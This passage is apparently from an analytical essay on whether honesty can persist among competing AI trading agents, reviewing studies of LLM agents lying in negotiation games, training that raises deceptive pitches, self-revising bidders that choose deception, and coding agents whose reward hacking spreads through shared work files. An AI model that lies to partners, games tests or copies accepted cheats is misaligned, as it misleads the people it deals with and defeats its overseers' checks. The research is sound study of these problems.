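The researchers then calculated from the average scores which types of agent would spread. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a cooperative population and a deceptive one were both stable, so the outcome depended on the starting mix. In the Coin Game, where two players collect coins on a grid and can take each other's, the agents that only maximised their score took over from every starting mix. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperation did better in the prisoner's dilemma because rules like tit-for-tat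 are easy to write as code, whereas the Coin Game requires reasoning about space and time, which is harder to program. An honesty norm may therefore need rules simple enough for partners to check, even if all code is public.

Reading code is also error-prone. The researchers tested whether models could tell from a program's code if it would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right about 88% of the time when the programs' class names were hidden, and 84% when random text replaced all the names in the code. Its error rates of about 12% and 16% are above the roughly 9% that norm enforcers could tolerate in the earlier example. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the test also counts as errors the uncooperative programs that the model wrongly trusted. Newer models probably read code better.

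The agents' programs used the opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards. The agents relied increasingly on what their opponents had done.

### Do different models treat promises alike?

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent can be honest without being cooperative. In each round of the experiment, five agents privately planned a move, publicly announced one and then made their actual choice. The researchers mixed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick two at a time, across six games of ten rounds each.

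One game was the diner's dilemma, in which five diners split the bill equally. Each is better off ordering an expensive meal, but if everyone does, they score 2 each, compared with 3 each if everyone orders a cheap one. When Claude and GPT agents played together, both models began by announcing cheap meals and ordering expensive ones in about 90% of cases. By the fourth round they had stopped lying and were announcing the expensive meals they had been ordering all along, but they still scored 2 each.

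Llama did badly in mixed groups because it tended to act as if the other agents' announcements were true. When they announced cheap meals but ordered expensive ones, it ordered a cheap meal and shared the bill for theirs.

| One agent | Four other agents | Score of the one agent | Average score of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | GPT | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| Llama | Claude | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| Claude | GPT | 2.00 | 2.00 |

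These scores are for an agent that announced first. Llama did even worse when it announced last, because it had heard more false announcements by then. The gap lasted all ten rounds, and the game gave Llama no way to quit.

If users could switch models, they would have a strong reason to abandon Llama. A user who replaced Llama with GPT in a group of Claude agents would raise their score from 0.02 to 2.00. The Claude agents' average would fall from 2.62 to 2.00, because they would no longer have anyone to exploit. Shi and colleagues did not simulate switching, but the scores suggest that selection would remove trusting agents first.

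In the games where agents most often broke their announcements, more than 90% of the broken announcements contradicted a private plan the agent had written beforehand, so they were lies rather than changes of mind. No model lied at the same rate in every game. When playing only with copies of itself, Claude broke none of its announcements in one game and 62% in another. A developer therefore can't certify an agent as honest by testing it in only one kind of game.

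*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) also compared promises with actions. Agents in groups of five each decided how much of their money to put into a shared pool, and could tell each other beforehand what they would give. In some groups, an elected manager could reward or punish members.

With a manager, every mix of five different models reached 99–100% cooperation, though any contribution above zero counted as cooperation. Without one, cooperation held up in the mix that left out Qwen Plus but fell by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in every mix that included it. A single Qwen agent among four Claude agents still went along with them. In mixes that contained both Qwen and Grok 3, the two models most inclined to give nothing, both models' contributions had drifted towards zero by the last round.

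Punishment increased contributions more than it improved honesty. In groups made up only of Qwen agents, a manager raised cooperation from 0% to between 56% and 76%, but Qwen still broke 13% to 33% of its promises. When punishment became anonymous, the share of broken promises rose from zero to 2.0% for Claude, 2.4% for GPT-4o and 4.3% for Grok. These last increases could be due to chance, because each setting had only five trials, and Seyedin and colleagues don't report how much results varied between trials.

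Labels can also affect how well agents cooperate. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026), groups of 9 to 25 agents had to agree on a leader or on members to remove. When the agents could see every agent's model family, they split into factions by family, and their success rate fell from 96% to 81%. They also split when the researchers shuffled the labels or replaced them with colours, so the labels caused the split, not the underlying models.

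That experiment tested coordination, and no agent gained by lying. But visible labels would make it easier for a developer's agents to lie only to other developers' agents. The experiment suggests that agents may favour their own label even if no developer intended it. Seyedin and colleagues found no effect when they revealed model names, but their mixed groups were already cooperating almost fully, which left little room for an effect.

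### When more honest agents lead to more lying

*Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception* (Song, Sarkadi and Han, 2026) found that trying to support honesty by releasing agents that always tell the truth can backfire. The study simulated 900 agents, which were simple programmed strategies, not language models. Truth-tellers never checked anyone, investigators told the truth and checked others, and deceivers misled their partners.

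| Payoff of the agent below, when it meets: | Deceiver | Truth-teller | Investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiver | 0 | 0.10 | −0.15 |
| Truth-teller | −0.10 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Investigator | 0.15 | −0.25 | 0 |

Deceivers beat truth-tellers, investigators beat deceivers, and truth-tellers beat investigators because truth-tellers don't spend effort on checking. Left alone, the population cycles among the three. Song and colleagues made some agents permanent truth-tellers or permanent investigators and let the rest copy others that earned more. They compared a grid on which each agent had four neighbours, a *scale-free* network in which a few agents had many connections and most had few, and a population in which every agent dealt with every other.

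| Network | Permanent truth-tellers when deception peaked | Deceivers at the peak | Permanent investigators when truth-telling peaked | Truth-tellers at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 13% | 85.1% | 29% | 66.0% |
| Scale-free | 2% | 88.8% | 1% | 74.1% |
| Fully connected | 30% | 70.0% | 20% | 80.0% |

Permanent truth-tellers increased deception among the other agents over a wide range, while permanent investigators reduced it. The payoffs show why. Let D, T and I be the shares of deceivers, truth-tellers and investigators in a fully connected population. A deceiver earns more than an investigator if

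0.1T − 0.15I > 0.15D − 0.25T,

which simplifies to T > 0.3, since the shares add up to 1. Once permanent truth-tellers exceed 30% of the population, checking is no longer worthwhile, and every agent that is free to change does best as a deceiver. The same method shows that truth-telling earns more than deception once investigators exceed 20%.

These thresholds match the peaks in the last row of the table, but they also make it unclear what the peaks measure. Song and colleagues describe the peaks as shares of the agents that were free to change, and report that the effects weaken as they add more permanent agents. Yet 70% is exactly the share of the whole population left after 30% have become permanent truth-tellers, and 80% is the share left after 20% have become permanent investigators. If the figures are shares of the whole population, deception in the fully connected case would decline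 after its peak only because fewer agents are free to deceive, and the remaining free agents would be no more honest.

The example game has the same weakness, although its honest agents can leave. When partnerships last ten rounds and lies are always detected, the share of honest conditional cooperators needed to out-earn liars is 5.6%. It rises to about 21% if 30% of agents are permanent unconditional truth-tellers, because liars then have a steady supply of victims.

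In other respects, the simulation is a poor match for trade. Two truth-tellers earn no more together than two deceivers, whereas honest trading partners make each other richer. The simulation's payoffs measure advantage over others, and Song and colleagues cite earlier work in which deception was evolutionarily stable only when agents cared about doing better than others. Investigators in the simulation are also unrealistically effective, because they never miss a lie.

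Who deals with whom can affect cooperation even when agents aren't permanent. In *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system*, Song, Shen and colleagues (2026) simulated agents that could send a free signal of cooperation before deciding whether to cooperate. Under some strategies, agents sent the signal and then defected. On networks where agents had about four neighbours each, cooperation could survive, and it was highest when about one strategy change in 1,000 was random. In a population where any agent could meet any other, cooperation failed completely without random changes and barely improved with them. On a network, cooperators can form clusters and deal mostly with one another, but a purchasing agent that buys from whichever stranger offers the lowest price has no such cluster to rely on.

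## Does competition push updated agents toward deception?

The simulations of mixed populations and the example game both took their deceivers as given. In a real market, a liar appears because somebody's update produced it or because an agent learned to lie. If the updates that win more business also tend to make agents less truthful, liars will appear much more often than they would by accident.

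### Training agents to win

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this by training two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, speeches for election candidates and social media posts about news articles. In each contest, GPT-4o mini simulated 20 customers, voters or readers with different personalities, who each compared two messages and picked one.

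The researchers trained each model on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In a second version, they also trained it to predict what the audience had thought of each message. GPT-4o then checked about 1,000 new messages of each kind for deception. In sales, it looked for deceptive business practices, and in the other two settings, it looked for figures that were not in the source. The table shows the results of the second version.

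| Setting | Model | Win rate against the untrained model | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

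Deception rose in five of the six cases. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article said at least 78.

However, lies can't explain most of the extra sales. Llama's misleading pitches rose by only 0.3 percentage points, while its win rate rose by 5.9. Even if each additional misleading pitch had turned a certain loss into a win, they would account for only 0.3 points of that gain. Similarly, in the first version of the training, Qwen's misleading pitches rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, but its win rate barely moved. Exaggeration too mild for GPT-4o to count may have helped, but the models seem mostly to have learned to write more appealing pitches, while becoming slightly less truthful.

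The sales figures also rest on few cases. Llama's misleading pitches rose from about 23 to 27, which could easily be chance. El and Zou repeated every experiment with a second audience, defined by age, income and similar traits. The best evidence that the effect is real is that misleading sales pitches became more common in all eight combinations of model, training method and audience. The other results were less consistent. With the second audience, invented figures in election speeches did not increase on average, and those in social media posts fell in three cases out of four.

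The study's summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the figures come from different training methods.

All the models were instructed to stay true to the source, but some of their messages were still deceptive. El and Zou conclude that current safeguards are fragile. But they didn't test the models without this instruction, so nobody knows how many false claims it prevented.

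The customers in this experiment never received a product, so a false claim had no consequences. In the terms of the example game, q was zero and nobody enforced the norm. If buyers returned misdescribed goods and avoided the seller afterwards, different pitches would win, and training on those results might make a model more accurate. El and Zou similarly note that real users could penalise fabrications. They also tested Llama's pitches on people, who preferred the trained model's version 56% of the time, so the gain in persuasiveness was not limited to the simulated customers.

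### Traits that nobody selected

Training can make a model less truthful, even if lying itself isn't rewarded, if lies tend to appear in the messages that are. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how a trait's average changes under selection.

Let s be 1 for a message that contains a false claim and 0 for any other message. The average of s, written T, is then the share of messages with a false claim. Let ω be how likely the model is to write a given message after an update, divided by how likely it was before. After the update, the share of messages with a false claim is the old average of ω · s. Since ω averages 1, the change is

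ΔT = average(ω · s) − average(ω) · average(s) = Cov(ω, s),

which is the covariance between ω and s. The share rises if the update favours messages that happen to contain false claims, whatever the reason.

Suppose that 10% of a sales agent's pitches contain an invented detail, and that these pitches tend to be livelier. If training on sales makes them 1.2 times as likely, their share rises to 12%. The covariance is 0.12 − 0.10 = 0.02, equal to the increase in their share. The increase is the same whether customers liked the invented details or only the lively style.

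Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small Qwen model that was learning to answer multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with a hint from a user, and only correct answers earned a reward. Some of the trained models ended up following almost every hint, even wrong ones. This happened in one of three runs when the hints were right 50% of the time, in two of three runs at both 75% and 90%, and in none at 25% or less. This is probably because a model that can't yet do the arithmetic gets about a quarter of the answers right by guessing, so following hints helps only if they are right more often than that.

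The model could have learned the arithmetic instead, as it did without hints, when it answered 99% of questions correctly. Rewarding correct answers had taught some of the other models to defer to users.

The equation accounts for changes between two versions of a model, but it can't forecast the rest of training. It also doesn't imply that honesty must decline. If truthful messages win more often, training for success will make an agent more truthful.

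Animal breeding has the same side effects. Soubki and colleagues give the example of the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev, who in 1959 began breeding silver foxes for tameness alone. Within a few generations, the foxes also had floppy ears, curled tails and spotted coats. This complicates the comparison between AI development and domestication, because a breeder who fully controls one trait may still change others by accident.

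### A market that prices the wrong thing

The Price equation also describes a market, if ω is the number of copies an agent leaves relative to the average. Pilgrim and colleagues ran an experiment with such a market, which charged agents for every token, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%.

Each agent started with 1,000 units of money, earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong, and paid 1 unit per token. At first, an average agent used 309 tokens per answer, so it lost 209 units a round and would go bankrupt in its fifth round. By the end, average use had fallen to 160 tokens per answer.

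In a second market, tokens were free but agents were fined 500 units for a wrong answer. An agent had to be right more than 80% of the time to make money there, and accuracy rose from 37% to 94%.

Rewriting the instructions could also have changed accuracy without any selection, just as it may have changed agents' generosity in Vallinder and Hughes's sharing experiment. To measure this effect in the control, Pilgrim and colleagues removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents. Instructions still varied and passed from parent to copy, but success no longer affected which ones survived.

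The token market finished a statistically significant 57 points below the control's 67%. The control also makes the other market's success less impressive, because rewriting may explain the rise from 37% to 67%, and selection only the last 27 points.

Accuracy fell in the token market because working through a problem made agents more accurate but also used more tokens, which the market charged for. The correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82 across all 1,751 agents, and it was nearly as strong in the control. In eight of the ten token market runs, every agent at the end descended from a single founder, which never happened in the control.

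Honesty could decline in the same way. A sales agent that looks up its inspection records before describing a batch uses more tokens than one that just writes that everything passed. If tokens cost money and buyers never check, agents that skip the lookup will earn more and be copied more. Their reports would often be false, even though no developer had rewarded lying. Candid agents might also negotiate more slowly or close fewer deals, and a market that rewards speed or volume would then select against candour.

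Enforcement prevents this by penalizing false reports, as the fine penalized wrong answers. But the expected penalty depends on how often false reports are detected. If only one wrong answer in five had been detected in the second market, an agent that was always wrong would have paid an average fine of 100 units per answer and broken even.

### Is deception evolutionarily stable?

*Evolving Deception* makes the bolder claim that competition between agents that revise their own strategies gives rise to deception "as an evolutionarily stable strategy". The study covers 50 invented bidding scenarios. In one, a clothing brand wants an online shop built within 14 days for at most $5,000. Neither of the two bidders can truthfully offer this, because one could build it for $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other could finish in 10 days but needs at least $6,500.

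The bidders ran on six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max. GPT-4o played the client, whose only information came from the bidders. GPT-4o also acted as an auditor, comparing each statement with the bidder's true costs and abilities. After a session, one of the two bidders reflected on the outcome and rewrote its own instructions.

The main results compare agents before and after one such revision. The table gives averages across the six models when their instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception.

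| | Before the revision | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts won | 6% | 37% |
| Sessions with at least one false claim | 88% | 94% |
| Statements with a false claim | 48% | 63% |
| False claims per session | 3.3 | 3.7 |

Before any update, every model already made false claims in at least 84% of sessions. The revisions made deception somewhat more common but did not introduce it.

It is also unclear whether the additional false claims won the additional contracts. The agents won about six times as many contracts while making only about 10% more false claims per session. When Qwen's instructions allowed deception, its win rate rose from 12% to 56% while its false claims per session fell slightly, from 3.88 to 3.82. The agents also learned from the client's feedback, which could have improved their bids in other ways.

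The figures also have problems. The win rates before the revision match those from contests with one statement per bidder. In those contests, no model won more than 12% of the time in either bidder's position, even though the client had instructions to pick one of the two. And if each bidder makes one statement per session, the share of sessions with a false claim should equal the share of statements with one, but the table's first column lists 88% for sessions and 48% for statements.

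Even with perfect figures, the experiment would not test evolutionary stability. A test would have to compare what a resident type and a rare mutant each earn. With two bidders per contract, liars that compete with each other win half the time on average, so deception is evolutionarily stable against truthful bidders if a truthful bidder wins less than half of its contests with liars. To find out whether liars could invade an honest population, researchers would need to measure how often a liar beats a truthful bidder when most bidders are truthful. *Evolving Deception* reports no such test, has no population in which types could spread, and has its agents revise their instructions only once.

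A smaller experiment comes closest to comparing honest and deceptive types. It used ten scenarios and three models, all with permission to deceive. One group of agents revised their strategies without guidance, a second was advised not to lie because being caught would ruin their reputation, and a third was encouraged to deceive.

Agents could win after either kind of advice. Gemini won every contest after the advice against lying, and Kimi won 90% after the encouragement to deceive. The researchers then tested each strategy in nine unseen scenarios. Qwen won all of them with its deceptive strategy and 67% with the supposedly honest one, while agents without a revised strategy won 11% to 22%. The researchers conclude that deception transfers better to new situations.

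But the agents advised against lying still lied, so a contest between them and openly deceptive agents compares two groups that both deceive. About 40% of the advised agents' statements contained false claims, and Gemini and Kimi made more than five false claims per session, compared with fewer than four after unguided revision. The study interprets this increase as greater rhetorical effort, although it defines the measure as a count of deceptive claims.

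The study is more informative about how agents become deceptive. When the agents reflected on how to win, they often chose to deceive. Gemini did so in 80% of turns without any guidance. Some agents later made excuses, and Kimi called its misleading claims "bluffing". If developers let agents rewrite their own instructions after lost deals, many of the new versions may lie more, and users who copy successful agents would help spread those versions.

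Clients in the study never discovered a lie or dealt with the same bidder again, so the ruined reputation mentioned in the advice was not a real risk. Liars also do best under these conditions in the example game, so the study's results don't contradict it.

### Copying a cheat without retraining

An agent's behaviour can also change without any update, when it reads what others have done. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with coding agents. *Reward hacking* means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. Each agent was given a programming problem with one wrong test, which a correct program would fail. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it wrote code to pass the faulty test anyway.

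Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could read a file of its teammates' earlier work, marked as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The model and the rule against cheating were the same throughout.

Agents often cheated without another agent's example. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions that said the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. Of the 68 lone agents who read that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with only 4 of the 68 team agents who didn't read it.

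Rejecting a cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance lowered the share of agents that cheated from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw those cheats still cheated.

An agent may lie to a trading partner but not cheat on a test, or the reverse. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, yet it lied to suppliers in the vending test. How often models cheat also varies between experiments. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) found that cheating can spread through code and shared memory from agents built on small open models to stronger commercial ones. Vaid notes that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did in that study.

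How much carries over to honesty depends on why the agents copied. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat may act as permission, or may show the agent a method that works. The second explanation should matter less for lying, because an agent needs no example to invent a stock figure. But permission could spread easily. If a group of sales agents shares a log of past deals, one entry in which a false delivery date won a contract might be enough for the others to treat lying as allowed.

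### When lies spread faster than profits

In invasion analysis, lying spreads only if liars earn more than honest agents. But Vaid's agents copied a cheat as soon as they saw it, before anyone could compare long-term results. This spread is more like an infection, and an honesty norm needs better detection to withstand it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that six other agents see each lie that succeeds, and that each of them has a 10% chance of becoming a liar as a result. While liars are rare, every successful lie then creates 0.6 new liars. If a liar continues until someone catches and permanently excludes it, it gets away with (1 − q)/q lies on average. Lying spreads if each liar creates more than one other:

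0.6 · (1 − q)/q > 1.

Honest agents can therefore stop it only if they catch more than 37.5% of lies. In the example game, catching about 6% was enough when partnerships lasted ten rounds. The real requirement could be higher, because this calculation assumes that nobody copies a lie after it is caught, but Vaid's agents copied rejected cheats.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest work of six neighbours. One agent in each network always cheated, 64 were always honest, and no work carried a label. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the other agents that cheated on the first of two problems rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

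Copying can't explain all of this. The original cheater had only six neighbours, so at most about 3 of the first 11 percentage points could have come from agents that saw its work. Some of the others may have cheated because they saw honest agents fail. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, and none did when the file was empty. Sales agents might respond similarly if they saw truthful competitors losing deals.

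The spread also had limits. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The habit was also weak outside the conversation where an agent had picked it up. Agents that continued in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they had seen an accepted cheat and 32% of the time if they had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Restarting an agent may therefore remove a bad habit it learned from others, unless a shared memory brings it back.

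### Do warnings stop it?

Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. After one warning in the team's chat, 12 of 80 cheated, and after two warnings, 2 did. In the large networks, warnings held cheating at 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them.

A warning was much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. After the same warning, 82% of agents cheated when the cheat was marked as accepted, compared with 20% when it had no label. Placement also mattered, since a note that an honest agent left in the file of past work, above its own code, had almost no effect.

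For trading agents, this suggests that a warning about a false report should reach other agents before they see the report succeed. That will often be impossible, because a buyer may discover a faulty batch only weeks after the sale, when the supplier's agents have already recorded the deal as a success.

Similar behaviour has appeared outside Vaid's experiments. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that agents that came across the message board used in the attack on Hugging Face typically joined in. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work on mathematical problems, and cheating suddenly spread among them. Other agents tried to counter the cheats but lacked the tools. They could object, but an honesty norm also requires that agents can refuse to deal with cheats.

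## What could keep enforcement alive?

An agent can refuse to deal with liars only if it still checks what its partners say. In the models so far, checking disappears because agents that skip it become more common or because a developer removes it. Language-model agents can also check less without any update, once their partners have proved reliable.

Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured this with a survival game. Four agents each know one part of a password, and the survivors escape if one agent submits the full password. An agent can pay a coin to check a teammate's part. An agent that submits a wrong password dies, and if nobody submits a password, a random agent is eliminated. Three agents ran on the model under test. The fourth followed a script so that Chen could control when the fourth was right.

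| Model | Checks per game with no memory of earlier games | Checks per game with memory and a teammate that is always right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 |

Checking less was usually sensible. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which hardly reduced its checking, scored worst in every scenario where the scripted teammate sometimes failed, and 99% of its deaths came from the penalty for submitting nothing. The scripted teammate made mistakes but didn't lie, and each model had only five runs with the reliable teammate. Still, the results suggest that telling agents to check everything is a poor remedy, and that it would be better to make moderate checking worthwhile.

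### Test lies

Designers of blockchains, the shared public ledgers behind cryptocurrencies, call this problem the *verifier's dilemma*. If a system deters all cheating, its checkers have nothing to find. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) proves that, for any fixed rewards, cheating can become so rare that the expected reward for catching it no longer justifies the effort of checking. According to *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017), this dilemma led to a split in the Bitcoin ledger in July 2015 that temporarily disrupted the whole network.

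Teutsch and Reitwießner designed TrueBit, a system in which strangers perform computations for a fee and other strangers check them. TrueBit plants errors in about one task in 1,000 and pays a jackpot to whoever catches one. If checkers were paid just for checking, they could take the money without doing it. If they were paid only for the errors they found, and no errors were planted, they would have no reason to check when they expected none.

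A market for AI agents could plant lies in the same way. To see how many it would need, suppose that in the example game checking costs an agent k per round, and that a share p of its partners are test agents that always lie. With an honest partner, an enforcer loses k/(1 − δ) by checking. With a test agent, it loses c + k in the first round and leaves, while an unconditional truth-teller loses c/(1 − δ). If enforcers catch every lie, checking is worthwhile when

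p · (c/(1 − δ) − c − k) > (1 − p) · k/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to

p > k/(δ(c + k)).

With c = 1, δ = 0.9 and k = 0.02, the threshold is about 2.2%. It rises to about 3% if enforcers catch only one lie in five. Both the game and this calculation are illustrations and don't come from a published study.

Test agents also waste their partners' time. At the 2.2% threshold, they lower an enforcer's average earnings from 19.8 to about 19.3 per partnership, a bigger loss than checking causes.

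Ordinary traders could instead tell an occasional test lie and reveal it afterwards. A buyer that misses one such lie loses little, so the market would have to reward buyers that catch these lies. If one report in 1,000 is a test and checking costs 0.02 per report, the reward has to exceed 20, which is as much as an agent earns in a whole honest partnership. If one report in 100 is a test, the reward has to exceed only 2.

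Checkers must not know which reports are tests. In TrueBit, the worker prepares a right and a wrong answer and publishes a coded fingerprint of each, so it can't change them later. A random draw then decides which it submits. The draw depends partly on a number that only the worker knows, so checkers learn the result only after deciding whether to object. If the draw picked the wrong answer, the worker then reveals the right one, and the customer loses nothing. A supplier could commit to a true and a false stock figure in the same way.

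Teutsch and Reitwießner call the attraction of planted errors the system's "Achilles' heel", because people will look for ways to win the jackpot without checking anything. A worker might tip off a friend, or pose as a checker and catch its own error. TrueBit therefore requires deposits larger than the expected jackpot, and the total payout shrinks when more than two people claim it. Teutsch and Reitwießner also estimate that customers would pay an extra 500% to 5,000% of the task's cost, partly because checking a computation means doing it again, whereas counting a delivery of cables takes far less effort than making them.

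*A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) replaces the planted errors and jackpots with a simpler rule that every chosen checker must submit its own answer. Similarly, a market could withhold the supplier's figure until the buyer reports how many cables arrived, so the buyer can't skip the count. But this works only for claims the buyer can measure, so it would not expose a supplier that invents a rival customer.

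### Would real liars do the job?

*The corruption of honest signalling* (Dawkins and Guilford, 1991) argues that animals often don't check signals thoroughly because checking takes time and energy and can be dangerous. Instead, they rely on signals that are easier to assess but less reliable, and test them occasionally. A predator that has learned to avoid yellow-and-black prey seldom tastes any again, so a few harmless mimics survive. Testing is more worthwhile when cheats are common, so it keeps their numbers low but does not eliminate them.

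On this view, a few real liars could keep enforcement alive without any planted ones. But in the example game, by the time liars become common again, too few enforcers may remain to stop them. A market can avoid this delay by keeping the number of test lies steady.

Dawkins and Guilford also describe when animals can safely rely on memory. Hens fight when they first meet and then remember who won, so they don't have to keep fighting. Red deer stags can't do this in the mating season because their condition changes too quickly. An AI agent whose developer updates it every few weeks is more like a stag, so other agents should check it again after each update.

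Chen's experiment suggests that the timing of test lies matters too. When the scripted teammate failed in two consecutive games, Claude Sonnet 4.6 directed 57% of its checks at that teammate over the run, compared with 24% when the two failures were far apart and about the same with no failure. Isolated test lies may therefore have little lasting effect, but repeated ones could ruin the reputation of an honest supplier that told them for the market, which is a reason to use separate test agents.

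The models also differed in whom they checked after a failure. Opus and Sonnet checked the whole team more, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro focused on the teammate that had failed. If agents respond as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did, a test lie might mainly increase checks on the test agent, which would do little to protect the market from other agents that lie.

### Visible rules

Honest agents could also shun partners that don't check, as Chassang's norm enforcers do, but they would need to see which partners have a checking rule. Economists have studied a similar question about preferences. In their models, an agent chooses according to its preferences, but how fast those preferences spread depends on what it actually earns.

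Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya proved in 2007 that if agents can see each other's preferences, a stable population must earn as much as it could with everyone following the same strategy. If agents can't see them, a stable population must play a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can earn more by changing only its own action. In a single round of the example game, the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to lie.

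The first result still holds if agents see each other's preferences nearly every time, at least when no agent chooses its actions at random. By contrast, even a slightly noisy view lets selfish machines take over in Ely and Szentes's economy of self-copying machines, probably because the noise is of a different kind. In the 2007 model, an agent sees its partner's preferences either exactly or not at all, so it can spot a small deviation as easily as a large one. In Ely and Szentes's model, small deviations are the hardest to see. If this difference explains the results, reading a partner's exact rules most of the time would protect honesty better than getting a vague impression of them every time.

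### Agents that fake the signal

Visible signals can help cooperation get started, but other agents may copy them. *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (Robson, 1990) showed that cooperative mutants who recognise one another by a secret handshake can bring cooperation to a single-round prisoner's dilemma. The cooperation is only temporary, because a second mutant can give the same signal and then defect.

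In Wiseman and Yilankaya's *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma* (1999), once mimics have ruined one handshake, cooperators with a different one can spread until mimics copy that too. As mutations become very rare, the population cooperates half the time on average. The published version claims only that cooperation occurs "a positive fraction of the time". In simulations with more frequent mutations, cooperation could last for long periods, especially when it earned much more than mutual defection and the gain from cheating was small.

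Developers may speed up both halves of this cycle. *Efficiency and stochastic stability in normal form games* (Man, 2012) assumes that mutations changing both an agent's signal and its behaviour are much rarer than mutations changing only one. A new handshake needs both changes, whereas a mimic that arises among cooperators only has to change its behaviour. Mimics therefore have an advantage in nature, but a developer can make both changes in one release.

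Handshakes can also arise without anyone designing them. Knight, Harper and colleagues compared 164 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in populations of two to 14 players, in *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms* (2017). They had trained three of the strategies to take over populations, and two of these developed a handshake. One cooperated twice, defected once, and then cooperated only with partners that had done the same. The strategies that best resisted invasion all used handshakes.

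That protection has two drawbacks for an honesty norm. If the handshake includes a defection, agents start every partnership with the equivalent of a lie. The handshake also turns away honest agents that don't know the code. Knight and colleagues took the opponents from an existing library, so mimics could not evolve in response to the new handshakes. The strategy described above did have some protection against mimics, because it retaliated if a partner defected after completing the handshake.

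A false checking rule is also hard to notice. An agent can display the rule "I check every partner" but save effort by never checking. Because it otherwise never lies, other agents have no reason to drop it as a partner.

*Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability* (2025) describes a way to confirm independently that an agent uses the prompt, settings and language model it has declared. This would expose a developer that publishes one set of rules and runs another, but it would not show that the agent follows the rules it was given. In Chen's experiment, agents that remembered earlier games checked up to 85% less than agents with the same prompt and no such memory.

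Test lies could fill this gap by revealing which agents check, since an agent that never checks will never report a test agent. Suppose enforcers catch one lie in five and partnerships last ten rounds on average. An enforcer would then have about a 71% chance of catching a test agent that lied every round. Only 2.3% of enforcers would miss three test agents in a row, so an agent that missed all three would probably not be checking. Honest agents could then shun it for its behavior, without having to trust the rule it displayed.

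### Training agents to enforce

A developer could train its agents to keep checking their partners and to act on what they find. Whether this worked would depend largely on the partners used in training. If they were all honest and the reward was profit, checking would only reduce the reward, so training would tend to remove the checking. By the formula above, more than 2.2% of the training partners would have to lie for checking to increase profit.

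Two experiments are relevant here, although neither trained agents to enforce a norm. Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, wrote enforcement into the prompts of eight agents, which went out to eat in two groups and split the bill. The agents had one of four strategies:

- **Cooperator-punishers** order the cheap meal and punish anyone who orders the expensive one.
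- **Easy-going cooperators** order the cheap meal but never punish.
- **Reluctant cooperators** order the expensive meal until someone punishes them, and the cheap one from then on.
- **Moralists** order the cheap meal and punish defectors, those who fail to punish defectors, and those who let such failures pass.

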